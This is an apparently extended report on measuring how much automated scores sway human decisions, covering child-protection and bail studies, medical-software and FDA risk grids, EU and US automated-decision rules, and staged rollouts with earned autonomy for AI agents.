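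Their test is whether a person's answer can change the result. A system fails if it asks for an answer and ignores it, or if every answer leads to the same result. They do not count the power to stop the machine as a way of changing its result, although they accept that stopping it can be a vital safety measure. This distinction is too strict for decisions about people, because a veto can change what happens to someone, depending on what follows it. A reviewer who blocks a false debt notice has changed the outcome for the person who would have received it, but blocking a hospital discharge achieves much less if nobody then books an appointment.

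Reviewers may also fail to use their formal power to overrule the machine. Chiodo and colleagues list failures such as fatigue, too little time to react, too little authority and a lack of courage. They warn that the law can make reviewers scapegoats for errors that the arrangement gave them no real chance to prevent.

### Child-protection workers and faulty scores

A software fault in Pennsylvania provided an unusual test of whether people notice when a machine is wrong. In August 2016 Allegheny County gave its child-protection hotline staff a tool that scored each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was 18 or more, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory screen-in", and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. For part of the time the tool used wrong inputs, so some of the displayed scores were too high or too low.

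In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction to compare recalculated scores with the scores staff had seen and the decisions they had made. Staff investigated only 66% of the reports labelled mandatory, so in this case the tool's nominal influence was greater than its actual influence. The figure fell to 57% when the label was a mistake. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, staff investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, against about 30% of the others.

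Staff investigated reports that should have carried the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared, even when it was more than 12 points too low. This is close to the counterfactual experiment of holding the correct score high while varying the displayed score, and it suggests that the displayed score had almost no influence on decisions about those children. Yet the investigation rate for such reports had risen from 58% to 71% when the tool was introduced, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. The tool may have prompted staff to look harder at family histories, whatever score it displayed.

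The staff had advantages that others may lack. They could consult the original records, which the fault had not affected, and they had done the job without a score before 2016. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the tool's introduction would do as well. The fault also did not affect reports at random, so those with wrong scores may have differed from the rest in other ways.

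A later randomised trial in Colorado supports the idea that a score can matter without people following it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children whose cases came before teams of child-protection workers between November 2020 and March 2022. The teams could see a risk score for a random selection of families, and they consulted it in at least 73% of those cases. They investigated the same overall share of children when they could see the score as when they could not, and no more of the children with high scores.

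With the score available, however, the teams' investigations shifted towards children at greater risk of harm, and hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%. The teams' notes suggest that the score drew their attention to information it did not contain, such as a recent change in the family's circumstances. Checking only whether high scores led to investigations would have shown almost no influence here, so evaluators also need to compare decisions made with and without the score.

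The trial is stronger evidence than Dane County's in one respect, because about 170 workers took part. Grimon and Mills note that an earlier analysis of the Dane County trial covered a single judge. But the Colorado and Pennsylvania tools displayed little more than a number. A system that gives fluent written arguments for its recommendations might sway people more, and neither study tested one.

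### Whether the stakes change the influence

The stakes of a decision are distinct from the machine's influence on it, but they may affect that influence. When a mistake would be serious, people might check the machine's output more carefully, or they might rely on it more.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested this with an invented disease. Online participants examined 40 simulated X-rays of block-shaped creatures, first alone and then with an AI that misdiagnosed 12 of them. One group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose part of a £1.50 bonus if they did badly. The other read that it was life-threatening, with £4.50 at risk and a stricter standard. Everyone received the full £4.50 in the end.

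The high-stakes group took longer, as Johnson had expected. Contrary to Johnson's other predictions, they were no more accurate and accepted more of the AI's mistakes. In the low-stakes group, when participants had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, taking one standard deviation longer than usual went with roughly triple the odds of keeping their answer. The estimates for the two groups imply that extra time made almost no difference under high stakes, although the paper's summary describes participants as deferring more to wrong advice the longer they took.

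This experiment was small, with 52 people in the analysis, and losing a few pounds is far less serious than losing a patient. It is also unclear how far the framing changed what participants felt was at stake, because the median rating for the task's importance was the highest available in both groups. The Allegheny staff, who were dealing with real children, often resisted wrong scores.

The direction of the effect is therefore uncertain. But if people might defer more to the tool when they are afraid of making a mistake, even with the same screen and instructions, an influence of 0.1 measured in a low-stakes pilot may not hold for the serious cases that come later. Whoever extends the tool to those cases has to measure its influence again.

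### "Solely" automated decisions in European law

Some safeguards in European data-protection law depend on how much a machine influences a decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Read literally, "solely" would let an organisation avoid the article by adding an employee who approves whatever the machine produces. Chiodo and colleagues criticise Article 22 for treating human involvement too simply and overlooking how much its forms differ.

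A second gap appears when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. The German credit agency SCHUFA gave banks scores predicting whether people would repay their debts, and the banks decided whether to lend. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide whether Article 22 applied to SCHUFA. It held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. According to *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, a note by the law firm Bristows, the court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it. The case then returned to a court in Wiesbaden, which had to decide whether a German exemption allowed the scoring.

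The court considered what happened in practice rather than the nominal roles. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that it relied on the German court's description, according to which a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". That is a sensible place to start, but it is an override rate, and override rates don't show whether the score changed the decisions. If the bank would have refused nearly all the same applicants because of their income, the score would have changed very little. To establish influence, a court would also need to know what happened to similar applicants with better scores.

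"Strongly" has no number attached either. A bank that almost never lends to someone with a poor score clearly meets the description, while Virginia's judges, whose decisions the score influenced by only about 0.06 near the cut-off, presumably would not. It is much less clear whether a lender whose decisions follow the score half the time would meet it.

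## Rules that combine stakes and influence

Regulators have tended to combine stakes and the machine's influence in a grid, asking for more evidence or stronger safeguards as both increase. Considering both lets them treat a program that reminds doctors of rare cancers differently from one that sends cancer patients home, even though the stakes are the same, and avoid burdening a film recommender as heavily as an automatic bail system. The grids are fairly consistent about what counts as serious harm but differ on how much influence is enough to matter. Regulators also tend to judge influence from a description of the system's role rather than measure it.

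### The medical-software table

The best-known grid comes from *Software as a Medical Device* (2014), published by the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators. The grid covers medical software that is not part of a hardware device and has four categories, from I (lowest impact) to IV (highest).

| Stakes | Output used to treat or diagnose | Output drives care | Output informs care |
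|---|---|---|---|
| Critical condition | IV | III | II |
| Serious condition | III | II | I |
| Non-serious condition | II | I | I |

A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious decline. With a serious condition, accuracy still matters for preventing lasting harm or needless procedures such as biopsies, but treatment is not normally urgent. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

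The columns describe how the output is used. Software falls under "treat or diagnose" if its output leads to immediate or near-term action. It "drives" management if it helps with a diagnosis or treatment, sorts patients by urgency or guides the choice of next test. It "informs" management if it offers options or background that will not trigger any action soon.

A program that determines whether a mole is malignant is therefore in category IV, while one that tracks the same mole's growth to supplement a doctor's other information is in category III. IMDRF puts an aid for diagnosing irregular heartbeats in category II and a program that estimates healthy people's risk of migraine in category I.

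Moving down one row lowers the category by one, and so does moving one column to the right, until the category reaches I. If we number the rows 3, 2, 1 from the top and the columns 3, 2, 1 from the left, the whole table reduces to one formula:

Category = stakes + influence − 2, with a minimum of 1

Informing a doctor about a critical condition thus gets the same category, II, as diagnosing a non-serious one. That makes sense only if harm falls from the top row to the bottom by about as much as the machine's influence falls from the left column to the right. In the Dane County and Utah bail trials, advice had roughly an eighth to a fourteenth of the influence of full automation. A fatal stroke is surely more than fourteen times as harmful as a migraine. The comparison is loose, since the trials involved judges rather than doctors and the categories have no numbers attached. But it suggests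 that the table lowers the category too much for a modest role when a patient's life is at stake.

Two sensible provisions make the rows depend on influence as well as stakes, because someone without the time or training to question an output will probably follow it. One mark of a critical condition is that urgency may leave the user little time to reflect on the output, while in the other two rows the user has a chance to spot a bad recommendation. IMDRF also treats a serious condition as critical if lay people will use the software without professional support.

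IMDRF offered the table as a shared vocabulary, not as a legal classification. According to Greenlight Guru's *SaMD classification*, few people use the table on its own, though European guidance on medical devices matches its categories to the EU's risk classes.

### What the 2025 document adds

IMDRF's *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025) supplements the table. It also covers software inside hardware devices, and it divides influence into smaller parts. Assessors consider whether the output comes early in a patient's care, as in triage, or late, as when software sets a dose. They also consider whether the output adds to existing practice or replaces part of it.

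The document describes four degrees of autonomy:

- A non-autonomous output is something the user considers while making a decision.
- A supervised output takes effect without approval, but a user watches and can intervene.
- A conditionally autonomous system acts alone in some cases only, for example by filtering out normal findings and sending abnormal ones to a clinician.
- An autonomous system's output affects care without any action by a user.

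DERM, the skin cancer model, would be conditionally autonomous at a hospital that let it discharge patients whose lesions it labeled benign and sent everyone else to a doctor. The 2014 table has no column for models that decide some cases alone and leave the rest to a doctor.

IMDRF also asks assessors to count indirect harm, such as a biased input that makes a hospital's decisions worse even if nobody can point to an injured patient. It suggests setting the probability of software failure to 1, because experts have not agreed on how to estimate it. Assessors then ask what would follow if the output were wrong. A useful side effect is that a developer cannot argue for a lower rating by citing an accuracy that testing has yet to establish.

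Assessors are supposed to choose the category before considering any risk controls, but it is unclear how they should treat human review. A doctor's check of every discharge reduces the software's influence, and perhaps its category, if the check is part of the software's intended use, but it should not affect the category if it is a risk control. American drug regulators have been more willing to take such checks into account.

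### The FDA's model risk

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a similar grid for a narrower purpose. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI that companies use to produce evidence on the safety, effectiveness or quality of drugs. It does not cover drug discovery, or office tasks that cannot affect patients or study results.

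The FDA combines two factors into what it calls model risk. Model influence is how much the model's evidence contributes relative to other evidence on the same question. Decision consequence is how significant the harm from a wrong decision could be, considering the harm's severity and probability. Assessors rate the two separately, and the consequence rating should stay the same whatever role the model plays.

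Both ideas come from V&V 40, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' standard for establishing the credibility of computer simulations of medical devices. A company that relies entirely on a simulation to show that an artificial heart valve will not crack needs much stronger proof that the simulation is right than a company that has also tested real valves in a laboratory. The engineers had physics-based models in mind, and the FDA adopted only the standard's general concepts. Because of this origin, influence here means a share of the evidence. An engineer can read that share from a test plan, but a doctor or judge who sees a score may give it far more or less weight than any plan specifies.

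The FDA works through two hypothetical examples. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so in earlier trials every participant stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants from their baseline characteristics and laboratory results, and send them home. The model risk is high because both the model's influence and the consequence of a wrong decision are high. The model alone determines who stays, and someone wrongly sent home could have the reaction where proper treatment is not available.

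In the second example, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injectable drug is. The wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also independently measures the volume in a representative sample of each batch. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the model risk as medium.

That second rating is right for some faults and wrong for others. Suppose the manufacturer measures 50 vials from a large batch that the camera has passed. If 10% of the vials in the batch are underfilled, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 1% are underfilled, the chance is 0.99^50, or about 61%. The sample will almost certainly reveal a widespread fault but will probably miss a rare one. The camera has little influence over the batch as a whole but nearly complete influence over a single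 vial, because it is the only check on vials outside the sample. The rating therefore depends on which of these the assessor is considering.

Model risk determines how much evidence the company should provide. The company assesses this risk in the third of seven steps, after defining the question and the model's role. It then plans its tests, carries them out, documents the results and decides whether the model is adequate. For a low-risk model, the FDA may ask for very little information. For a high-risk model, it may ask for full details of the design, data and training, and it expects stricter performance criteria. The FDA leaves the boundaries between low, medium and high risk to judgement, and strongly encourages companies to discuss their ratings with it early.

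The guidance was still a draft in mid-2026, according to FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and there is no sign of a final version since. In January 2026 the FDA (2026) and the European Medicines Agency released ten general principles on the same subject. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the FDA's commissioner and its chief AI officer had since left. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as a contact, said it was unclear who now governed the agency's AI work. Even a final version would only make recommendations, and companies could take another approach that satisfied the law.

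### Predictability in place of influence

Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, proposed a different second axis in *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (2016). Dhar maps problems by how predictable they are and how much harm each error does. An upward-sloping line, the automation frontier, separates problems that suit machines from those that people should keep. High-frequency trading is hard to predict, but a machine can do it because each mistake loses little money. Where mistakes do serious harm, as in driving, the machine has to be right far more often.

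A simple calculation produces a line of this kind. Let m be the machine's error rate, h the human error rate, C the cost of an error and S the amount saved on each case by not paying a human. Automation is cheaper on average when mC is less than hC + S. If the machine makes more errors than the human, that means:

C < S / (m − h)

Suppose a human costs $20 a case and errs 2% of the time. A machine that errs 4% of the time is worth using alone only if an error costs less than $1,000. If the machine's error rate falls to 2.5%, the limit rises to $4,000, and at 2% or below there is no limit. Like the earlier formula for expected harm, this one doesn't account for correlated errors and requires measuring every harm on a single scale.

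Predictability depends on the problem and the available data, whereas influence depends on what an organisation does with a model's output. A hospital can reduce a model's influence by rewriting a procedure, but this doesn't change how hard the disease is to predict. Better data can move a problem across Dhar's frontier without any change in procedures. Dhar uses predictability to judge whether a machine should decide, while the regulators use influence to judge how much proof a proposed role requires. IMDRF deliberately leaves out the probability of failure, on which Dhar's answer depends, by setting it to 1.

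### The European AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reduces the grid of stakes and influence to two yes-or-no tests. The test for stakes is whether a system's use appears in Annex III, a list that covers fields such as employment, education and essential services. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples including software that sorts CVs, scores exams or rates borrowers. Systems on the list are "high-risk" and are subject to requirements such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. A separate rule covers AI in products that already need outside safety checks, including many medical devices.

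The test for influence is in Article 6(3). A system on the list escapes high-risk status if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision. As the law firm Cuatrecasas explains, it has to meet one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a human has already done.
- It detects patterns in decisions without replacing the human assessment.
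- It performs a task that prepares for an assessment.

Providers judge for themselves whether they qualify, according to the law firm Freshfields. But a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, according to a lawyer quoted in ITPro's *European Commission opens public consultation on long-awaited draft for high-risk AI guidelines*. Profiling broadly means evaluating people's personal characteristics automatically. Scoring a job applicant or borrower usually involves profiling, so many advisory scores remain high-risk however little anyone relies on them.

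The condition about preparatory tasks is the hardest to reconcile with the evidence on influence. A program that summarises case files may influence decisions even though it is used at the start of the process, so whether it is exempt should depend on that influence.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Only one of the harmonised standards had appeared by October 2026.

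### American rules

American rules combine the same two tests but differ widely in how much influence a system must have on a decision before they apply. The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Colorado passed a general AI law in 2024, and California's privacy regulator completed its rules on automated decision technology in 2025.

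| Rule | Decisions covered | Influence that triggers the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado, as passed in 2024 | "Consequential decisions" about jobs, education, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare, and legal or essential government services | The output is a "substantial factor": it assists the decision and is capable of altering it |
| EU AI Act, Annex III | Listed uses such as hiring, education and credit | The system materially influences the outcome, or profiles people |
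| US federal memorandum | Decisions with significant effects on rights, safety or access to services | The output is a "principal basis" for the decision |
| California privacy rules | "Significant decisions" about jobs, education, finance, housing and healthcare | The technology decides without genuine human involvement |

Some software scores job applicants for a recruiter who also reads every CV and makes the final choice. Colorado's definition covers this software because the score could change the outcome. In Europe it would almost certainly be high-risk because it profiles the applicants. If the recruiter worked for a US federal agency, coverage would depend on whether the score was a principal basis for the choice. California's privacy rules would not cover the software, provided that the recruiter knows how to interpret the score, considers other relevant information and has the authority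 to reject the score.

California also has a much broader rule for the same software. Since October 2025, its civil-rights regulations on employment have covered systems that merely facilitate a human decision. Lawmakers who want to prevent discrimination have good reason to regulate systems that influence decisions only weakly, because a slight bias against one group can add up across many decisions. A right to opt out of automation serves a different purpose and makes more sense where a machine has replaced the human.

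These thresholds are far apart. Virginia's risk score, with an influence of about 0.06, is "capable of altering" a sentence, but nobody would naturally call it the principal basis for one.

The federal memorandum gave agencies until April 2026 to put minimum practices in place for what it calls high-impact AI, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring and human oversight. Under a September 2026 executive order, agencies now write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (FDA, 2026), so newer federal documents may use that term. California's privacy rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to meet the duties on notice, opting out and explanation. In 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed its act from February to June 2026 to allow time for revision, so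 the wording in the table shows how the state first set the act's scope and may not describe current duties.

### When a grid ranks risks wrongly

All of these schemes share a weakness that the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox described in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox showed that grids combining the frequency of a harm with its severity can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. He estimated that a typical grid can correctly and clearly rank less than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Grids do worst when more frequent harms tend to be less severe, and can then be less accurate than choosing at random.

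Cox's example applies directly to stakes and influence. Suppose each is scored from 0 to 1, a score above 0.5 counts as high, and the true risk is the product of the two scores. A tool with stakes of 0.375 and influence of 0.375 is low on both, so the grid rates it low, and its true risk is about 0.14. A tool with stakes of 0.70 and influence of 0.05 is high on stakes, so the grid rates it medium, but its true risk is only 0.035, a quarter of the first tool's.

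In both cases the stakes and the influence add up to 0.75. Whenever they do, a tool the grid rates low has a true risk of at least 0.125 and a tool it rates medium has a true risk of at most 0.125, so the grid ranks the two groups in reverse order of risk. This pattern is plausible because organisations often give machines a smaller role when more is at stake, and the rules reward them for it.

Cox recommends using such grids cautiously, not abolishing them. Regulators can reply that they use theirs to decide how much evidence to request, often before anyone has numbers to multiply. A crude rating may be good enough for that, and it makes a company discuss harm and influence separately. This reply is weaker once a system is in use, because the organisation can then estimate its error rate, its influence, the harm per error and the number of cases, and compare systems on the product of the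 four. The number of cases deserves particular attention because none of these grids multiplies by it. Robodebt, for example, did its damage through hundreds of thousands of individually modest demands.

### The incentive to call a tool advisory

A company can reduce its duties under most of these rules by giving its system less influence. This is often good, as when the vial manufacturer in the FDA's example earns a lower rating by measuring real vials, which makes patients safer. It is harmful when a company changes only its description of the system's role and not the role itself. In the IMDRF table, software for a critical condition is in category II if it only informs doctors, but it belongs in category IV if they in fact act on its output immediately.

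Providers may have a growing incentive to describe their tools modestly. According to Hogan Lovells' *AI as health care*, the FDA has relaxed its oversight of tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently. Whether clinicians can do so depends on the tool's design, but whether they will depends on their workload and habits, which can't be determined from a label. The amended AI Act also defines an AI system's safety function by the purpose its provider intends, so the provider's description matters a great deal there too.

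The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) tries to close the gap. BRCC's *When does AI become "high-risk"?* explains that a company does not avoid high-risk status just because a human formally remains involved. It matters whether decision-makers systematically rely on the system in practice, as it did in the SCHUFA credit-scoring case before the EU's top court. The law firm Gowling WLG says a company also cannot avoid high-risk status by dividing one system into harmless-looking modules. If a company's contracts forbid a high-risk use that its advertising promotes, the advertising prevails, according to the compliance company Enzai.

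The Commission published this draft in May 2026 and has promised a final version by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy. The guidelines will not be legally binding, but national authorities are likely to use them as a starting point.

California defines the human's role instead of the machine's. A reviewer does not count as human involvement if they cannot interpret the score, consider no other information, or lack the authority to change the outcome. This would exclude an employee whose only task is to approve the output, but it would be harder to apply to a competent reviewer with full authority who agrees with everything because they are tired.

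Regulators usually have to classify a system before anyone has used it, so they can't yet measure how much it influences decisions. They have to rely on the provider's description and perhaps a simulation. A rating based on these is a prediction about how people will behave, and it should lapse unless data from real use confirm it. If doctors follow an "advisory" tool in nearly every case where they would otherwise have disagreed with it, the regulator should reclassify it as a tool that decides.

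## Stages of introduction and the order in which uses are extended

An organisation that introduces a system in stages can learn how often it is wrong, and how much it sways decisions, before it can do much damage. A stage is a period of use in which the set of cases, the machine's role and the amount of human review stay fixed. Before changing any of these, the organisation should require the system to pass a gate, which means meeting a set standard of evidence and receiving someone's approval. If performance falls, the organisation can return the system to an earlier stage or switch it off, which engineers call rollback.

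### The seven stages

| Stage | What the machine does | What the human does |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past cases | Scores closed cases | Compares the scores with what happened |
| Silent running | Scores live cases, hidden from whoever decides | Decides every case as before |
| Advice | Shows its output to whoever decides | Decides every case with the output in view |
| Decision with prior review | Proposes a decision in every case | Approves or rejects each decision before it takes effect |
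| Decision with full retrospective review | Makes decisions that take effect at once | Checks every decision afterwards |
| Decision with sampled retrospective review | Makes decisions that take effect at once | Checks some decisions afterwards |
| Monitoring alone | Makes decisions that take effect at once | Watches overall results and complaints |

Testing on past cases harms nobody, and staff can easily repeat it whenever the model changes. The invented cancer clinic could run its model on last year's referrals and count the cancers it would have missed. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a fuller version for AI agents that map floods and fires from satellite images. Public archives of past emergencies hold the original request, the images available at the time and the map that analysts delivered, so an agent can redo the job and staff can compare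 the two maps. Before this comparison, the agent would attempt each benchmark task five times, because it might be right once and wrong on the next attempt. Some of these tasks would have no answer, for instance because cloud covers the flooded area.

Old records have gaps, however. A court never finds out whether a defendant it detained would have fled, so it cannot tell whether a model was right to recommend releasing that person. Organisations can also skip the comparison. Michigan began as such a test would, by running its fraud system over six years of old claims, but it then treated the results as findings against real people.

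Silent running shows whether the model works on live data, including records with missing fields and data from new equipment. For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers, some of whom used this stage to compare a new model with the current one or to persuade colleagues that it was worth adopting. Silent running can't show how people will react to the output, because they never see it. The model cannot cause harm at this stage, but the clinic may hold a high cancer score for a patient whom a doctor is about to send home. The clinic should decide in advance whether somebody outside the consultation may see such scores and step in.

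Once the machine gives advice, it can change what happens to people, so this is the first stage at which its influence can be measured. It can also do harm, because a doctor may follow a wrong label. With prior review, the machine's answer becomes the default. The organisation learns how often reviewers reject it, and each rejected mistake causes only a delay. But if reviewers approve everything, the owners wrongly believe that people are making the decisions when the machine is already making them alone.

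The move to retrospective review is the largest step, because a mistake now takes effect before anyone checks it. Suppose a machine at a large clinic closes 200 cancer referrals a day, 1% of them wrongly, and a doctor checks each closure five working days later. At any time, about ten people with cancer would wrongly believe they are well. Five days may hardly matter for a slow-growing skin cancer. If the machine were discharging people with suspected heart attacks, this check would come too late for most of those it got wrong. Full retrospective review therefore suits reversible decisions whose mistakes cause harm slowly.

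Sampling changes the purpose of the review to mainly estimating the error rate, because a doctor who checks 5% of closures will find about one in twenty of the mistakes. The review protects patients affected by the other mistakes only if it reveals a pattern that leads staff to look for similar cases.

Monitoring alone gives only indirect evidence. The clinic would watch for complaints, changes in the incoming photographs, and cancers that other doctors later found in people it had turned away. Complaints are a weak safeguard if people don't know about the decision, as in Michigan. One engineer told Shankar and colleagues that the hard part of monitoring was knowing which values should trigger an alarm. Others said that alerts from commercial monitoring services had not prevented failures. These interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, and the tools may have improved since. An organisation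 doesn't have to go this far and can keep a system at an earlier stage permanently.

An organisation can also limit how many people a new stage affects. Some companies in the interviews began with 1% of users and raised the share after further checks, a process that could take several months. When one company launched a chatbot this way, staff reported its odd replies and engineers wrote rules to block them. Starting small limits the damage from correlated errors. At 1% of users, a fault that would wrong 1,100 people in a full rollout would wrong about 11. But a small share can miss rare problems, and one engineer said the earliest stage was not a good sample of how a model would behave later.

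### Two routes to high-stakes automation

A health insurer might want a model to decide claims for $30,000 operations without human review. It could first let the model decide $30 claims on its own, then raise the limit to $300, $3,000 and finally $30,000. Or it could start by having the model advise staff on the $30,000 claims, and later let the model decide them.

The insurer learns how to run an unattended system by starting with small claims. It finds out whether its alarms work, how quickly a fault spreads and whether customers can get a mistake corrected, while each mistake involves little money. But success with small claims is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on large ones. A model that is right about 99% of physiotherapy claims may have had no transplant claims in its training data. Claims for expensive operations also involve longer files and rarer illnesses, and they give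 fraudsters more reason to study how the model behaves.

Starting with advice provides evidence about the claims that matter most, along with the objections of the experts who handle them. Its main drawback is that people correct the model's mistakes, which makes the model look better than it is. On the NICE assessors' figures for DERM, a hospital that counted only the cancers missed by the whole process would find that it missed about 2% with the human check and 5% after removing it, though the model had not changed. To avoid this surprise, the hospital has to record the model's output before anyone corrects it and count the model's errors separately.

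People also help the model in ways that such a record would not show. A nurse may retake a blurred photograph, so that the model scores a clearer one. If the hospital removes the nurse along with the reviewer, the model's own error rate may rise.

The insurer can combine the two kinds of experience by letting the model settle $30 claims and advise on $30,000 ones. Angelidis and colleagues recommend something similar for satellite mapping. Given the current evidence, they would let agents find images and draft maps for analysts to edit, and would consider letting the agents act alone only on minor tasks such as screening out cloudy images.

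The insurer should avoid raising the stakes and the machine's influence in one step. Suppose 2% of decisions are wrong when the model advises on small claims, and 6% are wrong after it starts deciding large claims alone. The large claims may be harder, or the model may have needed the staff's corrections. If the insurer had first used the model only to advise on large claims and found 3% wrong, it would know that removing the staff had added the other three percentage points, and it could restore their review. If it had found 5% wrong, the harder claims would explain most of the rise, and retraining the model on them would be the better response. The engineers in the 2022 interviews kept their changes small partly because small changes are easier to validate.

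### Automating only some of the cases

Under deferral, the machine decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a person. It can select cases by confidence, for instance by closing a referral only if the cancer score is very low. But a model can be confidently wrong. A rare cancer unlike anything in the training data might get a very low score instead of an uncertain one.

A more accurate system is also not necessarily better at declining tasks that can't be solved. Angelidis and colleagues re-examined a benchmark of map-analysis tasks in which the model with the best results on solvable tasks rejected only 17% of the unsolvable ones, while another model rejected 90%. Both were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. But skill at solvable tasks did not reliably predict skill at declining unsolvable ones in any of the three benchmarks that tested both.

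An organisation can therefore also send certain types of case to staff, however confident the model is. In *ClinGuard*, Wu, Nagori and colleagues (2026) use both confidence and type of case in a design for AI agents that coordinate hospital work, such as finding a patient a place in a nursing facility. The system sends cases to staff when its confidence is below a cut-off. The researchers suggest starting at 0.9, with higher cut-offs for irreversible actions. High-risk medical orders remain drafts until a clinician signs them.

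Asymmetric automation is a form of deferral in which the machine may grant something but only a human may refuse it. Suppose 800 of 1,000 benefit applicants are eligible. The machine approves 700 of the eligible applicants and 10 ineligible ones, and passes the remaining 290 to caseworkers. Most eligible people get their money at once, and nobody is refused a benefit because of a score alone.

The caseworkers, however, now see a group in which about two-thirds are ineligible, compared with a fifth of all applicants. They may start treating every file as suspect, and the 100 eligible people in the group also wait longer. If most of these people have irregular earnings, the delays will fall on those least able to cope with them. A wrong approval can also harm the applicant, since the agency may later demand the money back.

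Which outcomes a person needs to check depends on where a mistake would cause harm. Wrongly granting bail, for example, can endanger other people. In a skin cancer clinic, discharges need a human check, as at the hospital that Earnshaw and colleagues studied.

All forms of deferral tend to leave people with the harder cases. A benefits office might receive 800 simple claims a week that take 6 minutes each and 200 complicated ones that take 30 minutes each. If a machine handled the simple claims, staff would have 80% fewer cases but only 44% less work, because their hours would fall from 180 to 100. A manager who cut staff time by 80% would leave 36 hours, or about 11 minutes for each complicated claim. Even with enough time, the staff's error rate would rise. If they get 1% of simple claims and 10% of complicated ones wrong, their overall rate would go from 2.8% to 10% without anyone doing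 worse work. New staff would also no longer have simple claims to learn on.

Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko (2026), in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI*, worry about a different burden, false alarms. They propose that cheap models screen every case and more capable models examine the doubtful ones, so that people see only cases that are high-risk or still unresolved. This saves reviewers' time, but a serious case that the cheaper models wrongly clear may never reach a person.

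### Earned autonomy

Several proposals from 2026 turn these ideas into explicit rules for gaining and losing autonomy. The most detailed, *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026), describes a software agent with a separate level of autonomy for each skill. The agent first observes, then writes drafts that a supervisor reviews in full, then produces outputs that a person approves before they take effect, and finally works alone under monitoring.

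Beyond the first drafting level, promotion depends on the correction rate, which is the share of outputs in a batch that a human had to correct. The rate must be below a fixed limit and lower than it was three batches earlier. If the organisation has a validated automatic quality score, enough outputs must also pass that. A human must then authorise the promotion on the record. Demotion happens automatically when the correction rate rises too high or the system's uncertainty about unfamiliar cases exceeds a limit. It makes sense to require human approval only for promotion, because a mistaken promotion can harm the people whose cases the agent handles, while a mistaken demotion mainly wastes staff time.

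A falling correction rate can also mean that reviewers have stopped paying attention. Suppose an agent's error rate stays at 10%. An alert reviewer who catches nine errors in ten corrects 9% of outputs. After months of routine, the same reviewer catches three in ten and corrects 3%. If the limit is 5%, the agent now meets both conditions on the correction rate because the reviewer got worse. Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness and recommend periodically planting known errors to see whether reviewers find them.

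Their formula also requires an improvement, so an agent that needed no corrections in any batch could never qualify. Once an agent works alone, people step in only when something unusual comes up, so the correction rate becomes a weaker warning when the organisation most needs one.

Automatic demotion also requires people who can take the work back. The engineers in the 2022 interviews could switch to an older or simpler model when a new one failed, but the benefits office that had cut its staff time to 100 hours a week would suddenly need another 80 hours, and trained caseworkers are hard to find quickly.

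These rules have had little practical use. Weber and Taneja ran a small demonstration with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition and a language model as the judge. It tested whether their system could recover when requests moved to a new topic, but not whether the rules promoted or demoted agents correctly. Wu and colleagues, whose system also gains autonomy for each type of task and loses it automatically, have tested parts of their design on past patient records and proposed a pilot at Duke University. Angelidis and colleagues offer a protocol that nobody has yet carried out, and they found no published replay or silent-running study of an agent in their field. The three-level scheme of Zabolotnii and colleagues is also a proposal. Only the older parts, such as silent running, gradual rollout and rollback, have a record of real use.

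### Aviation's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has planned a sequence that runs for decades. The dates below come from its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) and are forecasts based on industry expectations.

| Level | Who decides and acts | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 1: assistance | The human, with information or suggestions from the system | First approvals in 2025 |
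| 2: human-AI teaming | The human or the system, with the human able to oversee and override everything | First approvals around 2035 |
| 3A: supervised advanced automation | The system, with a human as a safeguard | First approvals around 2035 |
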